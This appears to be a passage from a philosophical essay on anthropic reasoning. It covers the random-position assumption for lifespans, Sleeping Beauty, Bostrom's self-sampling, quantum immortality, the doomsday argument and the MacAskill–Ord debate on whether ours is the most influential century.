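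The random-position assumption would therefore keep very long lives from dominating the agent's decisions, as the leverage penalty was meant to do. But its usefulness is a poor reason to believe the assumption. One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* objected that a probability should reflect the world as well as possible, and should not be changed because it leads to problems in calculating value.

A commenter asked whether bystanders in the mugger's street, who can hear the offer but have no leverage of their own, may believe the mugger as long as they don't step forward to pay him. A reply described a lottery on a planet of 3↑↑↑3 people. Catherine wins, and someone dressed as an official asks for her ID card. However, one person in every 3↑↑3 is dressing as an official and stealing people's cards as a prank. These pranksters vastly outnumber the real officials, so Catherine has good reason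 to be suspicious, and so does everyone watching. The probability that the official is real is low because there are so many false ones, and it doesn't depend on Catherine being the winner.

We can use the same method to find how many agents in year 30 are at the start of a long life. If a thousand of them match the prior, 500 will die at 100 and 500 will live for ten billion years. A doctor who has known one of these agents since birth, and has the same information, will put its chance of a long life at one half. An agent that treats the present as a random moment will put it at one in a hundred million. The two could bet at odds both find very attractive, and if all thousand agents bet this way with their doctors, the doctors would win nearly all the money. The early-agent objection therefore seems right about long and short lives, at least where money is at stake.

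### Choosing a policy instead of locating the moment

An agent can also avoid the question of what to believe in year 30 by asking which rule for year 30 would have been best to adopt at the start, before it had any evidence about its lifespan. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011) applies this kind of reasoning to puzzles about people who don't know where or when they are.

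The best known of these is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? Halfers answer one half, because the coin is fair and she already knew that she would wake up. Thirders answer one third, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads.

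Armstrong looks for the right decision instead of the right probability. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can pay c dollars for a ticket that pays one dollar if the coin landed tails. The policy of always buying loses c once on heads and gains 1 − c twice on tails, so its expected total is

½ × (−c) + ½ × 2(1 − c) = 1 − 1.5c

She should buy at any price below about 67 cents if she wants the most money overall. If she cares about her average result per waking, the tails case counts only once, and she should pay no more than 50 cents. She can work out both prices without deciding how probable tails is when she wakes.

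This does require her to treat her choice as linked to the one she makes at the other waking. Armstrong bases the theory on "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about such links that become true when the agents hold them. He describes the theory as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before receiving its evidence.

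Someone who wants a belief to go with the policy can often find one. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) examines games in which payoffs simply add up across wakings. A thirder who uses causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause, always maximises her expected total payout in these games, but a halfer sometimes fails to. If each ticket costs 60 cents, a halfer refuses it because she thinks it is worth only 50, and so misses an expected gain of 10 cents. More complex games are less clear-cut, and James R. Shaw argued in 2013 that the thirder decides wrongly in one of them.

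An agent that knows its age has an easier problem than Beauty, because every life that reaches year 30 contains it exactly once. Suppose a treatment is available only in that year. It takes one year from agents who would otherwise die at 100 and adds 1,000 years to a ten-billion-year life. If all thousand agents from the doctors' bets accept it, together they lose 500 years and gain 500,000. Anyone choosing a rule for them at the start would tell them to accept. But an agent that treats year 30 as a random moment gives the long life a probability of 10^−8, expects to lose almost exactly a year, and refuses.

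A thirder would accept. Before seeing a calendar, she gives equal weight to every year of either life, since the two lives have equal priors. The ten-billion-year life has a hundred million times as many years, so she is almost certain at first that she is living it. The calendar then rules out all but one year of each life, which reduces the odds on the long life by a factor of a hundred million and brings them back to even. The random-position calculation includes the same reduction but leaves out the initial increase.

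One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* pointed out that Hanson, who invented the leverage penalty, accepts a rule like the thirder's. This rule multiplies the weight of a possible world by the number of copies of his own observations in it. Each of the two lives contains one copy of what the agent sees in year 30, so by this rule Hanson shouldn't count the date against a long life.

Another commenter thought the penalty was obviously wrong as a rule about belief, given updateless decision theory, but noted that a rule about values could have the same mathematical effect. An agent might care less about each individual when there are more of them. Applied to a single life, this resembles wanting one's *average* year to be good. A pleasant day in year 30 raises the average a hundred million times as much in a 100-year life as in a ten-billion-year life. An agent that cares about the average will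 therefore plan that day almost entirely for the short life, while still believing that the long one is just as likely. The resemblance doesn't hold for choices that affect how long the agent lives, because extra years of ordinary quality don't raise the average.

Making beliefs and policies agree can be harder in other problems. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether an agent using causal decision theory can arrive at the policy that was best at the start by adopting suitable beliefs about its position. In one part of the paper, those beliefs can cover the agent's future actions as well as its present state, but they must be independent of its utility function. This requirement is sensible because the agent could otherwise adopt whatever belief would justify the choice it already preferred. In the year-30 example, ordinary even odds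 already lead to the best policy.

Policy evaluation doesn't tell the agent which prior over lifespans to start with, and it removes the protection that came from treating the agent's position as random. Suppose an agent could give up every comfort of its first century to raise its prior chance of a 3↑↑↑3-year life by 10^−100. Under random positions, the extra chance would be worth about 10^−98 years, far less than a second, so the agent would keep its comforts. Under policy evaluation, it is worth 3↑↑↑3 years divided by 10^100, which is still too large to write out. An agent that maximises expected years and accepts the early-agent objection can refuse the sacrifice only if it already considers lives of that length, and its own power to bring them about, improbable enough.

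## Whether the present is a random moment of one's life

An agent in year 30 of its life might consider lifespans of 100 years and ten billion years equally likely. If it then treats the present as a random moment of its life, the probability of the longer lifespan falls to about one in a hundred million. The doctors' bets suggest that this is a mistake. But philosophers have defended similar principles for reasons unrelated to lifespan, so the assumption is not just a convenient way to stop long lives from dominating decisions.

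The philosopher Nick Bostrom states the most exact version of the idea that the present is a random moment in *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*. He calls a brief stretch of an observer's life an *observer-moment*. His strong self-sampling assumption is that one should reason "as if one's present observer-moment were a random sample" from all the observer-moments in its *reference class*, the moments that count as relevantly similar to it. The random-position assumption is the special case in which the reference class contains every moment of one's own life and nobody else's.

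Bostrom's first example is Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2. Posters on the walls explain this, but he forgets everything almost at once. Bostrom thinks he should always be two-thirds confident that he is in Room 1. If someone offered him a bet every five minutes, he would get 24 offers in Room 1 and 12 in Room 2, so he would break even by always betting on Room 1 at odds of two to one on. The length of a moment doesn't matter as long as all moments are equally long. Bostrom suggests measuring them by the amount of experience instead of by the clock, so an agent that slept through nine billion of its ten billion years would in effect have a life of one billion years.

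The conclusion about Mr. Amnesiac is hard to dispute, but his uncertainty differs from that of the agent in year 30. He knows how long his life is but not where he is in it, while the agent knows where it is but not how long its life will be.

### Choosing the reference class

Another of Bostrom's examples is closer to the agent's situation. A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. On tails it creates only the black-bearded man. Each man created spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on and a mirror. If a man sees in the mirror that his beard is black, how likely should he think it is that the coin landed heads?

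If each hour of each man's life counts as one moment, tails leads to two moments and heads to four. In either case, a man knows that his beard is black in only one of them. If the reference class includes every moment, the likelihood of being at that moment is 1/2 given tails and 1/4 given heads, so the man should give heads a probability of one third. The hypothesis with more moments becomes less probable, just as the longer life does. But if the reference class includes only moments at which a man knows that his beard is black, the likelihood is 1 either way and the probability of heads stays at one half.

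The agent in year 30 has the same choice of reference class. If the class includes every moment of its life, the random-position result follows. If it includes only the moments when the agent knows it is in year 30, the odds stay even. An agent can therefore accept the strong self-sampling assumption and still deny that the date is evidence against a long life.

Bostrom permits either choice. Earlier in the book he argued that the man in the lit room must update from what he believed in the dark, which favours tails. He withdraws that argument in this chapter because the man has learned the colour of his beard but has also stopped being someone in the dark, and the usual updating rule covers only what a person learns. Bostrom suspects that the choice of reference class will always be partly subjective, as he thinks the choice of an ordinary prior is.

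### The best case for a wide class

A good reason not to use the narrowest reference class every time is that doing so can discard evidence. Suppose two theories are equally likely at first, and on each there are three people in three rooms. On the first theory two of them have black beards, and on the second only one does. Finding that you have a black beard surely favours the first theory by two to one. But if your reference class contains only people with black beards, everyone in it will find a black beard on either theory, so your observation favours neither.

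Bostrom's main concern is cosmology. A big enough universe will contain deluded observers who measure almost any given value for any physical constant. With the narrowest reference class, our measurements couldn't favour a theory on which nearly everyone gets our results over one on which almost nobody does. That would make such theories impossible to test, so he concludes that the reference class must sometimes include moments quite unlike the present one.

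This is a strong argument, but it doesn't carry over to the length of a life. The two theories about beards differ in how many people see what you see, so anyone who counts those people gets two-to-one odds without sampling from a wider class. A 100-year life and a ten-billion-year life each contain one year 30, so counting favors neither.

Bostrom also tentatively suggests choosing the rule that would be right in the largest fraction of the moments at which it is followed. An agent that always assumed it was past its first century would do well by this standard, since it would be right in nearly every moment of a ten-billion-year life. But the dispute over random positions is about a different rule, which is to bet on a short life if the date is year 30. Half of the agents who follow that rule will lose, as in the doctors' bets.

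*Antropocentric Bias*, a paper on this kind of reasoning, treats sampling as ordinary statistics and illustrates it with coloured balls. If you get a green ball and don't know which of two groups it came from, it more likely came from the group with more green balls, and this inference doesn't require observers. The comparison can make sampling look more secure, but it assumes a process that picks out a ball, and no such process picked year 30 out of the agent's life to be its present.

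### Memory and the order of moments

Balls in an urn are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them changes no probabilities. The commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* noted that people remember their past and not their future, so the moments of a life don't seem to be exchangeable.

Unlike Mr. Amnesiac, an ordinary agent can use its memories to tell what stage of life it is in. A sixty-year-old remembers being thirty, so she can't mistake herself for a thirty-year-old. A thirty-year-old can tell she isn't sixty because she would expect to remember her fifties if she had lived through them. An agent with a working memory therefore never has to divide its belief among all the moments of its life. To treat the present as a random draw, it has to set its memories aside, give every moment an equal chance, and then bring the memories back as evidence.

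A defender can reply that setting knowledge aside is normal. People do it whenever they ask how likely their evidence was before they had it, and the black-bearded man does it when he sets aside what he knows about his beard. This reply is fair, so the memory objection doesn't refute the assumption. But the objection does show that the agent's situation, unlike Mr. Amnesiac's, doesn't force the agent to start from equal chances.

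The reply also doesn't help in the one case where memory does fail. To an agent that has no calendar and remembers only its last thirty years, every moment from year 30 onwards feels much the same. Such moments make up 71 percent of a 100-year life and nearly all of a ten-billion-year life, so random sampling slightly favours the long life. The large shift towards short lives appears only if the agent knows that it is young.

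The other difference between moments is that an agent reaches the early ones first. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Miller and Turchin point out that strong self-sampling ignores how anyone arrives at a moment. In their example, if a machine makes ten copies of a person at once, the person might expect a one in ten chance of being any given copy. If it makes each copy from the one before, with even odds at every step, the chance of being the last copy is only 1 in 1,024. Strong self-sampling treats the ten final copies alike in both cases.

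If routes matter, that supports the early-agent objection. Miller and Turchin worry that probabilities would then depend on a hidden fact, because two identical copies could have different chances of being you. This is a serious problem for theories of copying, but much less of one here, because a single life has only one route through it, and the agent remembers taking it.

A defender might answer that the order in which moments arrive doesn't settle which one is the present. A train passes its stations in order, yet a passenger who wakes up at a random time is most likely to be on the longest stretch of track. But that conclusion depends on her waking at a random time, and an agent that has been awake since the first station didn't.

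### Giving longer lives more weight

One can also keep the random draw and cancel its effect. The *self-indication assumption* is that the bare fact of existing favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Applied to moments, it multiplies the prior on each lifespan by the number of years in it. The random draw then divides by the same number:

P(N) × N × 1/N = P(N)

This is the thirder's calculation about the calendar in general form, and it removes the shift towards short lives for every lifespan at once.

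Weighting each possible lifespan N by its length, as P(N) × N, causes problems when there is no calendar. Suppose an agent with amnesia gives the ten-billion-year life a prior of one in a million and otherwise expects to die at 100. The weights are 10^−6 × 10^10 = 10,000 for the long life and about 100 for the short one, so the agent becomes 99 percent sure that it has the long life just from noticing that it exists. If its expected lifespan is infinite, it can't do the calculation, because the weights add up to the expected lifespan, and weights with an infinite total can't be turned into probabilities.

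Bostrom's best-known objection to the self-indication assumption is the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are left with two theories, equally supported by the evidence. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. *anthropic reasoning intro notes on bostrom*, a set of online reading notes, includes a more extreme version. If one theory implies a finite universe and another implies infinitely many observers, the assumption makes the second theory certain, though this is surely a matter for astronomers.

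The presumptuous philosopher is a damaging objection to the self-indication assumption as a rule for choosing between theories of physics, but it doesn't apply to the even odds of an agent that knows its age. The philosopher reaches odds of a trillion to one only because the larger universe presumably contains a trillion times as many people in his situation. If each universe contained exactly one such person, the extra weight he gives the larger universe would cancel against his smaller chance of being that person. The same cancellation occurs for an agent that knows it is in year 30, because each of its two possible lives contains exactly one year 30.

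The agent doesn't need the self-indication assumption to get these odds. The narrowest reference class gives the same answer in year 30, although it gives the wrong answer in the beard thought experiment. Someone who favors hypotheses with more people gets the beard case right but then has to defend the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. Neither approach gives a reason to lower the odds of a long life because of the date.

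### Why an immortal might expect to be old

Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, used the random-position assumption to argue against quantum immortality, the idea that an observer never dies from her own point of view. Some people infer this from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality. *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) sets out their argument that, however dangerous a situation is, some branch contains a version of the observer who survives it. Hugh Everett, who devised the interpretation, was convinced that it made him immortal, according to a biography quoted in *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses* (2023).

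Mallah divides all of a person's experiences into those within a normal lifespan and those at ages far beyond it. If life goes on forever, the second group is infinitely larger, and the chance of finding oneself in the first is zero. Mallah concludes that we aren't immortal, because we all find ourselves in the first. The physicist Max Tegmark, who had publicised the thought experiment behind quantum immortality, saw the same difficulty and wrote that if the argument for it were flawless, "I should expect to be the oldest guy on the planet". Tegmark answered that people usually die gradually, with awareness fading away, so there is no sharp line between surviving and dying. Mallah replied that fading in one branch does not affect the fully conscious versions of the person in the others.

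Mallah's conclusion is compatible with a life that has no last moment, provided that the amount of consciousness falls fast enough with age. Let S(t) now stand for the share of a person's consciousness, across all branches, that is left at age t. The total amount is the sum of S(t), the same sum that gives the expected lifespan. If S(t) halves at regular intervals, the total is finite and being young is unsurprising. If S(t) = 1/t, the total is infinite and the chance of being under 100 is zero.

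If the present is a random moment of an endless life, the chance of being under a million years old, or under any other finite age, is zero. Someone a billion years old could use the same reasoning to conclude that their life is more likely to end at two billion than to be endless. Every moment of an endless life would therefore be conclusive evidence that the life is not endless, which makes the reasoning look suspect.

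Mallah considers the objection that people in the normal part of an endless life would go wrong by reasoning this way. He replies that they make up a vanishingly small share of all observers, so the method almost never fails. But an observer who is a million years old already knows, without the method, that she has lived far longer than anyone expected. The people who need the method are of normal age, and if they are immortal, it gives all of them the wrong answer.

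A different argument of Mallah's is stronger and does not depend on anyone's age. If a device kills someone in half of the branches, only half as much of that person's consciousness is left. If the deaths took several minutes, those minutes would obviously be terrible for the people dying, and their deaths would then add nothing to the survivors' lives. Mallah concludes that, for all practical purposes, the device carries a 50 percent chance of death.

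*Falsifiable Tests* concludes more cautiously that quantum immortality conflicts with the standard laws of quantum mechanics but not with any known evidence. Mallah would count everybody's age as evidence against it. But that argument depends on treating the present as a random moment of one's life, so the more cautious conclusion seems better supported.

Miller and Turchin, who think quantum immortality is quite likely, describe another strange result. Before going to sleep, a woman guesses the tenth digit of π. She will wake only if her guess is right or seven quantum coins all land heads. If she wakes, she should be about 93 percent confident that she guessed correctly, because seven heads are so unlikely. But if she is certain she will wake, she can apparently reach that conclusion before she falls asleep, and so learn something about π without any evidence. If she instead follows her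 own path forward in time, she would say that her guess is probably wrong and that she will then wake because all seven coins land heads.

Miller and Turchin treat this as a dilemma about how to count observers. It can be resolved more simply by not assuming that she is certain to wake. Her chance of surviving the night is about 11 percent, her guess has a one in ten chance of being right, and the 93 percent applies only if she wakes.

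### Why an infinite past might favour many lives

Huemer (2021), in *Existence Is Evidence of Immortality*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In outline, the argument is:

1. Time has no beginning and no end.
2. In unlimited time, any conditions that can recur will recur infinitely often.
3. If a person could live only once, the probability of being alive in the present century would be zero.
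4. You are alive now.
5. So people can live more than once, and you will live again infinitely many times.

Huemer supports the second premise with Poincaré's recurrence theorem, which says that a physical system confined to a limited range of states will almost certainly return as close as you like to its present state. The argument depends most on the third premise. Suppose your one life had a 1 percent chance of starting in the present century. Huemer argues that every earlier century was at least as likely, because all stretches of time are intrinsically alike. Your one life can start only once, so the chances add up, and over the last 200 centuries they come to an impossible 200 percent. Any smaller chance above zero would also add up to more than 100 percent over enough centuries, so the chance must be zero. In a blog post, *Disembodied Souls Are People Too*, Huemer argues more simply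 that if your birth had any chance of happening, it would have happened already in an infinite past, and you wouldn't be here now.

Mallah and Huemer reach opposite conclusions because they hold different things fixed. Mallah starts with a life and asks where in it the present falls. Any given moment is a smaller part of a longer life. Huemer starts with the present century and asks whether you are alive in it, which is more likely if you have more lives, since they cover more centuries.

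In *Immortal Beauty*, Jäger (2021) replied to Huemer with a calculation that includes both effects. Suppose that the universe lasts 100 centuries and that you live in either one or ten of them, with no memory of any other life. You then learn that you are alive and that it is, say, century 34.

| | One life | Ten lives |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that you are alive in century 34 | 1/100 | 1/10 |
| Chance that century 34 is now, if you are alive in it | 1 | 1/10 |
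| Chance of both | 1/100 | 1/100 |

The first row alone gives Huemer's result, the second row alone gives a shift like Mallah's, and together they cancel. You are bound to be alive in whichever century is the present one. Huemer's reasoning would be right if you had instead picked a century at random, looked it up in a complete list of who lived when, and found your own name. In an infinite universe both chances of being alive now are zero, and Jäger concludes that you should keep your prior.

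The second row uses a random draw, which is justified here because you have no idea which of your lives this is. An agent that remembers its whole life needs neither row.

Other replies dispute the claim that the probability of being alive now is zero. Täljedal (2020), in *A Note on Huemer's Claim to Immortality*, objects that it is only arbitrarily small, and that otherwise nothing could exist unless it existed forever. This objection is weak, because evidence that is extremely improbable on one hypothesis still strongly favours another on which it isn't. Täljedal's stronger objection is that if your infinitely many lives are scattered through infinite time, the chance that one of them falls in this century has no definite value. Huemer needs that chance to be above zero, and Jäger also notes that this needs some argument.

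McCutcheon (2020), in *Existence is not Evidence for Immortality*, denies that "I exist now" can support either view, because it is true whenever anyone thinks it. Huemer had anticipated this objection and pointed out that your existence is obviously evidence that your parents weren't infertile. McCutcheon answers that your being there to ask affects the probability that your parents were fertile because their fertility is a fact about you in particular. It doesn't affect the probability of a theory of personal identity, which is the same whoever asks.

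McCutcheon also rejects the presumptuous philosopher's way of counting. In one example, an immortal being, alone in the universe, sleeps while a machine prints letters. Whenever the machine prints a C, the being wakes, sees the next letter, forgets it and goes back to sleep. On theory A, one letter in a thousand is a C, and an E follows it a third of the time. On theory B, one letter in a million is a C, and an E follows it two-thirds of the time. If the being wakes and sees an E, McCutcheon thinks it should favour B by two to one, because Es would make up a larger share of its experiences on B. Someone who counted sightings of E per letter printed would favour A by 500 to one.

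*Secular Reincarnation* (Allen, 2025) argues that "I exist now" describes a different event under each theory of identity, and that once the statement's meaning is fixed, there is no neutral way to show that reincarnation makes it more likely.

Jäger accepts that existence could be evidence of many lives in some circumstances. Suppose that God tosses a coin and gives a woman one life on heads or m lives on tails, with no memory passing between them. A thirder should give heads a probability of 1/(m + 1). This is 1/11 if m is ten and zero if m is infinite, in which case she would be certain of her own immortality simply because she was alive. Jäger argues that this doesn't apply to us because we estimate the number of conscious bodies there will be from physics, and that number is about the same whether a few people live repeatedly or many people live once. It also wouldn't apply to the woman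 if m were finite and she learned from a note by her bed that this was her first life. Heads and tails would then each include exactly one waking like hers, so the odds would be even again.

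## Being among the earliest people

The woman learned from a note that this was her first life. Everyone alive today has similar but rougher evidence of their position, because we can estimate how many people came before us. The estimates range from about 50 billion to 100 billion. If humanity lasts for millions of years, we are among its earliest members. This is the early-agent problem, except that a different person occupies each position.

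### The doomsday argument

According to *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter found but didn't publish an argument that our early place is bad news, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* introduces the idea with two urns. One holds ten numbered balls and the other a million, and you don't know which is which. Suppose you draw ball number 7 from the left urn. That draw had a 1 in 10 chance if the left urn is the small one and a 1 in a million chance if it is the large one, so the odds are now 100,000 to 1 that it is the small one. Carter and Leslie treat your *birth rank*, your place in the order in which all humans are born, like the number on the ball.

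Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, works through an example with only two possibilities: either 100 billion humans will ever live, or 100 trillion. Your birth rank is 60 billion, and you start out 95 percent confident of the larger total. If you reason as if you were a random draw from all humans, you multiply each prior by the chance of drawing your rank:

100 billion people: 0.05 × 1/10^11 = 5 × 10^−13

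100 trillion people: 0.95 × 1/10^14 = 9.5 × 10^−15

The first product is about 53 times the second, so the probability of the smaller total rises from 5 percent to 98 percent. The calculation is the same as the one for the agent in year 30, but with people in place of years.

The doctors' bets have a counterpart here. Suppose there are a thousand civilisations in the proportions given by the prior, so 50 end after 100 billion people and 950 end after 100 trillion. Each contains one person with birth rank 60 billion, and 950 of these thousand people live in civilisations that will last. If they all bet on an early end at the odds Carter and Leslie recommend, most of them will lose. The self-indication assumption gives the same answer, because its extra weight on the larger total cancels the effect of the birth rank, as it did for the agent in year 30. Ken Olum defends this reply in *The doomsday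 argument and the number of possible observers*.

One objection to random positions is weaker here, though. An agent's memories connect year 30 to the rest of its life. A civilisation of 100 trillion is certain to have a 60-billionth member, but no particular person was certain to be that member, and she has no memories connecting her to the other members. Someone who grew up in a cell and knew only that she was human could reasonably spread her belief over every birth rank. But she would also have a reason to expect a large population, since almost everyone in the thousand civilisations belongs to a long-lasting one. She would start more than 99.99 percent confident of the larger total, and learning her birth rank would bring her confidence back down to 95 percent.

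Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reject that extra weight on large populations. They define a reasoner, Alice, by everything she knows about herself, including her birth rank k. If N people ever live, only one of them can have rank k, so the probability that Alice exists is a tiny constant ε as long as N is at least k. The probability that she is the person selected from the N is 1/N. The likelihood is therefore ε/N when N is at least k and zero otherwise, which favours smaller totals, as Carter and Leslie said. Radford Neal's rival method, from 2006, uses only the probability that Alice exists, so the likelihood is the same for every N large enough to contain her, and doomsday gets no support.

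So the dispute comes down to the factor of 1/N. Brewer and colleagues defend it by imagining a professor who writes a program to draw conclusions from its user's memories, but who can't predict which of the N people will use it. That would be a good model if something had picked Alice to run the program, but nothing did. One objection to the factor is that the last human alive would have to conclude that few people had lived before her. Brewer and colleagues accept this, but point out that she would have plenty of other evidence about the past and could hardly know she was the last. The inference is still just as odd, though it matters less in practice.

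It is also unclear who counts as a member of the population. Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument depends too heavily on this choice. Mogensen is less worried, because any inference from frequencies requires choosing which cases to count. Brewer and colleagues compare *Homo sapiens* with the whole genus *Homo* and find that Alice can run the calculation for either. Each total gets its own factor of 1/N, and her larger birth rank in the genus leads to a more optimistic forecast for the genus. They conclude that the choice makes no substantive difference as long as the class is at least as broad as the question. This answers the complaint about arbitrariness fairly well, but the factor of 1/N still needs a defence.

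### A prior of 10^−68 and an ordinary room

Carter and Leslie ask how many people will follow us. In *Pascal’s Muggle*, Yudkowsky takes a very large future at face value and asks how improbable it is that we should be the ones who influence it. The galaxies we could reach contain about 10^80 atoms, and he uses the same number, very loosely, for the centuries of life they might support. Roughly 10^11 humans have lived so far, for a century or less each. The leverage penalty's allowance for ten decisive occasions in each life adds a factor of ten. The prior for being one of the people in control is then about

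10 × 10^11 ÷ 10^80 = 10^−68

To overcome this, you need evidence that is 10^68 times more likely if you are one of those early humans than if you are someone else. That is 226 bits of evidence, since 2^226 is about 10^68. Yudkowsky points out that your eyes send your brain about a megabit every second.

A large quantity of data isn't enough by itself, because later beings might see the same things. Yudkowsky thinks ordinary experience is enough because, at face value, later beings don't see what we see. Only about 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries belong to creatures who find themselves in organic bodies on Earth, so you can identify yourself as one of them by looking around your room and checking your memories. Believing that you are special even among humans then takes little more evidence. If 10,000 people make a major contribution to saving the galaxies, picking you out from 10^11 humans takes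 another factor of ten million, or about 23 bits. Anyone who dismisses such a person as deluded because the role is so rare should, by the same reasoning, doubt that they are an Earthling.

Simulations of the past would weaken this evidence. Suppose that for every real person looking around a room, 10^20 simulated people have the same experience. You would then have only about one chance in 10^20 of being real. If the real early humans share influence over the future equally, each influences 10^80 ÷ 10^11 = 10^69 centuries of life, so your expected influence falls to 10^49 centuries, which is still enormous. Yudkowsky adds that the leverage penalty doesn't by itself require belief in these simulations, because our experiences are already rare enough without them.

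The penalty has worse effects when the numbers are larger. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist whose colleague has found simple equations for dark energy that fit petabytes of observations. The equations also imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people. The physicist assigns a probability of about one in a googolplex to being able to affect that many lives, so he tells his colleague the equations must be wrong. No evidence that fits in a human brain could change his mind. Yudkowsky meant this as a problem for the penalty, and it is a serious one, because the number of people a theory would let us create seems irrelevant to whether the theory fits the observations.

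The reassuring case is also incomplete, because the view of your room distinguishes you from later people in a large future but doesn't show that the future will be large. If humanity dies out soon, everyone who ever lives will have seen a place like Earth, whereas if there are 10^80 centuries of life, only about one in 10^69 will contain such a view. Someone who treats herself as a random draw from all of them should therefore count her room as overwhelming evidence that humanity will die out soon, which is the doomsday argument again with larger numbers. The 226 bits help only if she has another reason to believe in the large future or, as the example of the thousand civilisations suggests, doesn't treat her position as random when judging how long the future will be.

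### MacAskill's case for a very low prior

An early human's influence also depends on when in history the important choices arise. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought we live during "the hinge of history", the most decisive period humanity will face. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) describes two views that would support this. One is that we have weapons that could destroy us and have not yet learned to control them. The other is that we will soon invent something, perhaps a very capable AI, that lets whoever controls it fix their values forever. MacAskill measures a period's influence by the expected good one could do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it for later.

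In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) argued that the prior probability that ours is the most influential century should be tiny. He gave civilisation a 0.01 percent chance of lasting a trillion years, or ten billion centuries. That alone contributes a million expected centuries, which would make the prior one in a million. Counting only the first tenth of those centuries, to allow for the advantage of being early, raises it to 1 in 100,000. In March 2020 he corrected the method, saying that the prior should be 1/n if civilisation lasts n centuries, and that the overall prior should be the average of 1/n over the possible values of n.

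A tiny prior isn't always an obstacle, as with the twenty coin flips. We also believe what we see when a shuffled deck comes out in some ordinary-looking order. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls claims like this "fishy" and thinks the claim that ours is the most influential century is one of them, because bad reasoning on our part is an obvious alternative explanation. People in the time of Moses, the Reformation or the world wars could also have found good reasons to think their own age was decisive. If one century in a hundred looks decisive without being so, then looking decisive multiplies the odds by at most 100. That raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, while reaching 1 in 10 would take a factor of around 10,000.

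MacAskill also suggested that people who seem to live at the most influential time are especially likely to be in a simulation, because future historians would want to study that time. Carl Shulman replied that this hardly changes what such people should do. Suppose the real people can influence 10^60 future lives, while each of their 10^50 simulated copies can influence only its own. If they all make the same choice, nearly all of its effects still come from the real people.

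### Ord's prior and its exact form

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to the prior, which he thought was largely responsible for MacAskill's conclusion. He wrote that when time extends indefinitely in one direction, a prior should shrink with distance instead of staying level up to a chosen end point. Early times should also get more weight because extinction or a permanent fixing of values can happen only once, so it can happen later only if it hasn't happened already.

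Ord's example is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that each century has the same unknown chance h of such an event, and that every value of h from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The probability of getting through n centuries without the event is the average of (1 − h)^n over those values, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance that it happens in the next century, given that it hasn't happened yet, is 1/(n + 2). Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values of h near 0 and 1 and makes this chance 1/(2n + 2). After 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* without the event, the chance for the next century is 1 in 2,002 under Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,002 under the Jeffreys prior.

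The estimates based on counting centuries are already much higher than 1 in 100,000. Ord then counted people instead, arguing that history should be measured in lives. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the coming century counts as a twentieth of history so far. This makes the chance of a decisive event about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent with the Jeffreys prior.

Laplace's rule gives the event a 91 percent chance of first happening in the first ten centuries, about 8 percent in the next 90, and less than 1 percent in the next 900. Ord's first comment described this kind of prior as giving all three periods an equal chance, but his later comments have the correct form. The chance that the event first happens in century n falls roughly as 1/n² (1/n^1.5 with the Jeffreys prior), and the chance that it happens then if it hasn't happened before falls as 1/n. Each tenfold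 stretch contributes equally to the expected lifespan, which is infinite, because the probability of lasting n centuries is close to 1/n.

MacAskill raised several problems for this prior in reply:

- If the first person ever born used Laplace's rule to guess whether she would be the strongest person ever, she would say 50 percent, even if she knew that billions would follow.
- If there will be only three people, their chances are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which add up to 3/4, although one of them has to be the most influential.
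- The answer depends heavily on whether one starts counting from the first humans, the first farms or the first computers.
- The rule gives the same chance to a permanent victory for fascist values, for Kantian values and for any values at all, which can't be right.

The first two problems arise because MacAskill and Ord are asking different questions. Laplace's rule is about when something will first happen, and it leaves some probability that the event never will, which accounts for the missing quarter. MacAskill is asking about a maximum, and every finite group has one. In a commenter's example, the first year in which anyone was called Steve is likely to come early, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time. Ord agreed that he wouldn't use his rule for arbitrary superlatives. His case depends on decisive events being more like the first Steve, because they prevent whatever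 would have come later.

In its simple form, Laplace's rule makes the event too likely to have happened already. It gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the event would not have happened in the first 2,000 centuries. Ord conceded that this "reflects poorly on the prior". MacAskill suggested treating the choice of prior as uncertain too, in which case 2,000 centuries without the event would favour priors with very low rates. Ord agreed that this could reduce or remove the effect he had described. His weaker claim that the prior should decline with time still stands, but he noted that it is too vague to establish either MacAskill's conclusion or its opposite.

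MacAskill later set Ord's proposal aside as a red herring. He thought one should start from a uniform prior and treat any reasons to expect early people to be influential as evidence, which could then shift probability towards early times. The final probability is the same either way if one counts the same considerations once. The order matters only if starting from a tiny probability makes one require stronger evidence than necessary.

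### Short futures, and a second doomsday argument

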